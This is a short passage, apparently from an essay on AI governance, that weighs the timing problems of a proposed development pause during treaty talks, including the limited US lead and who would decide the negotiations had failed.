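The short lead is a problem for Lifland's plan too. The opening pause uses up the lead while diplomats talk, and a treaty with inspections on both sides could easily take longer to negotiate than the several months Westover thinks the United States has. Somebody would also have to decide when the talks had failed. Companies losing money during the pause would want to declare failure early, and pessimists might never want to declare it. The government could set a date for that decision in advance, but a rival that knew the date could wait for it.
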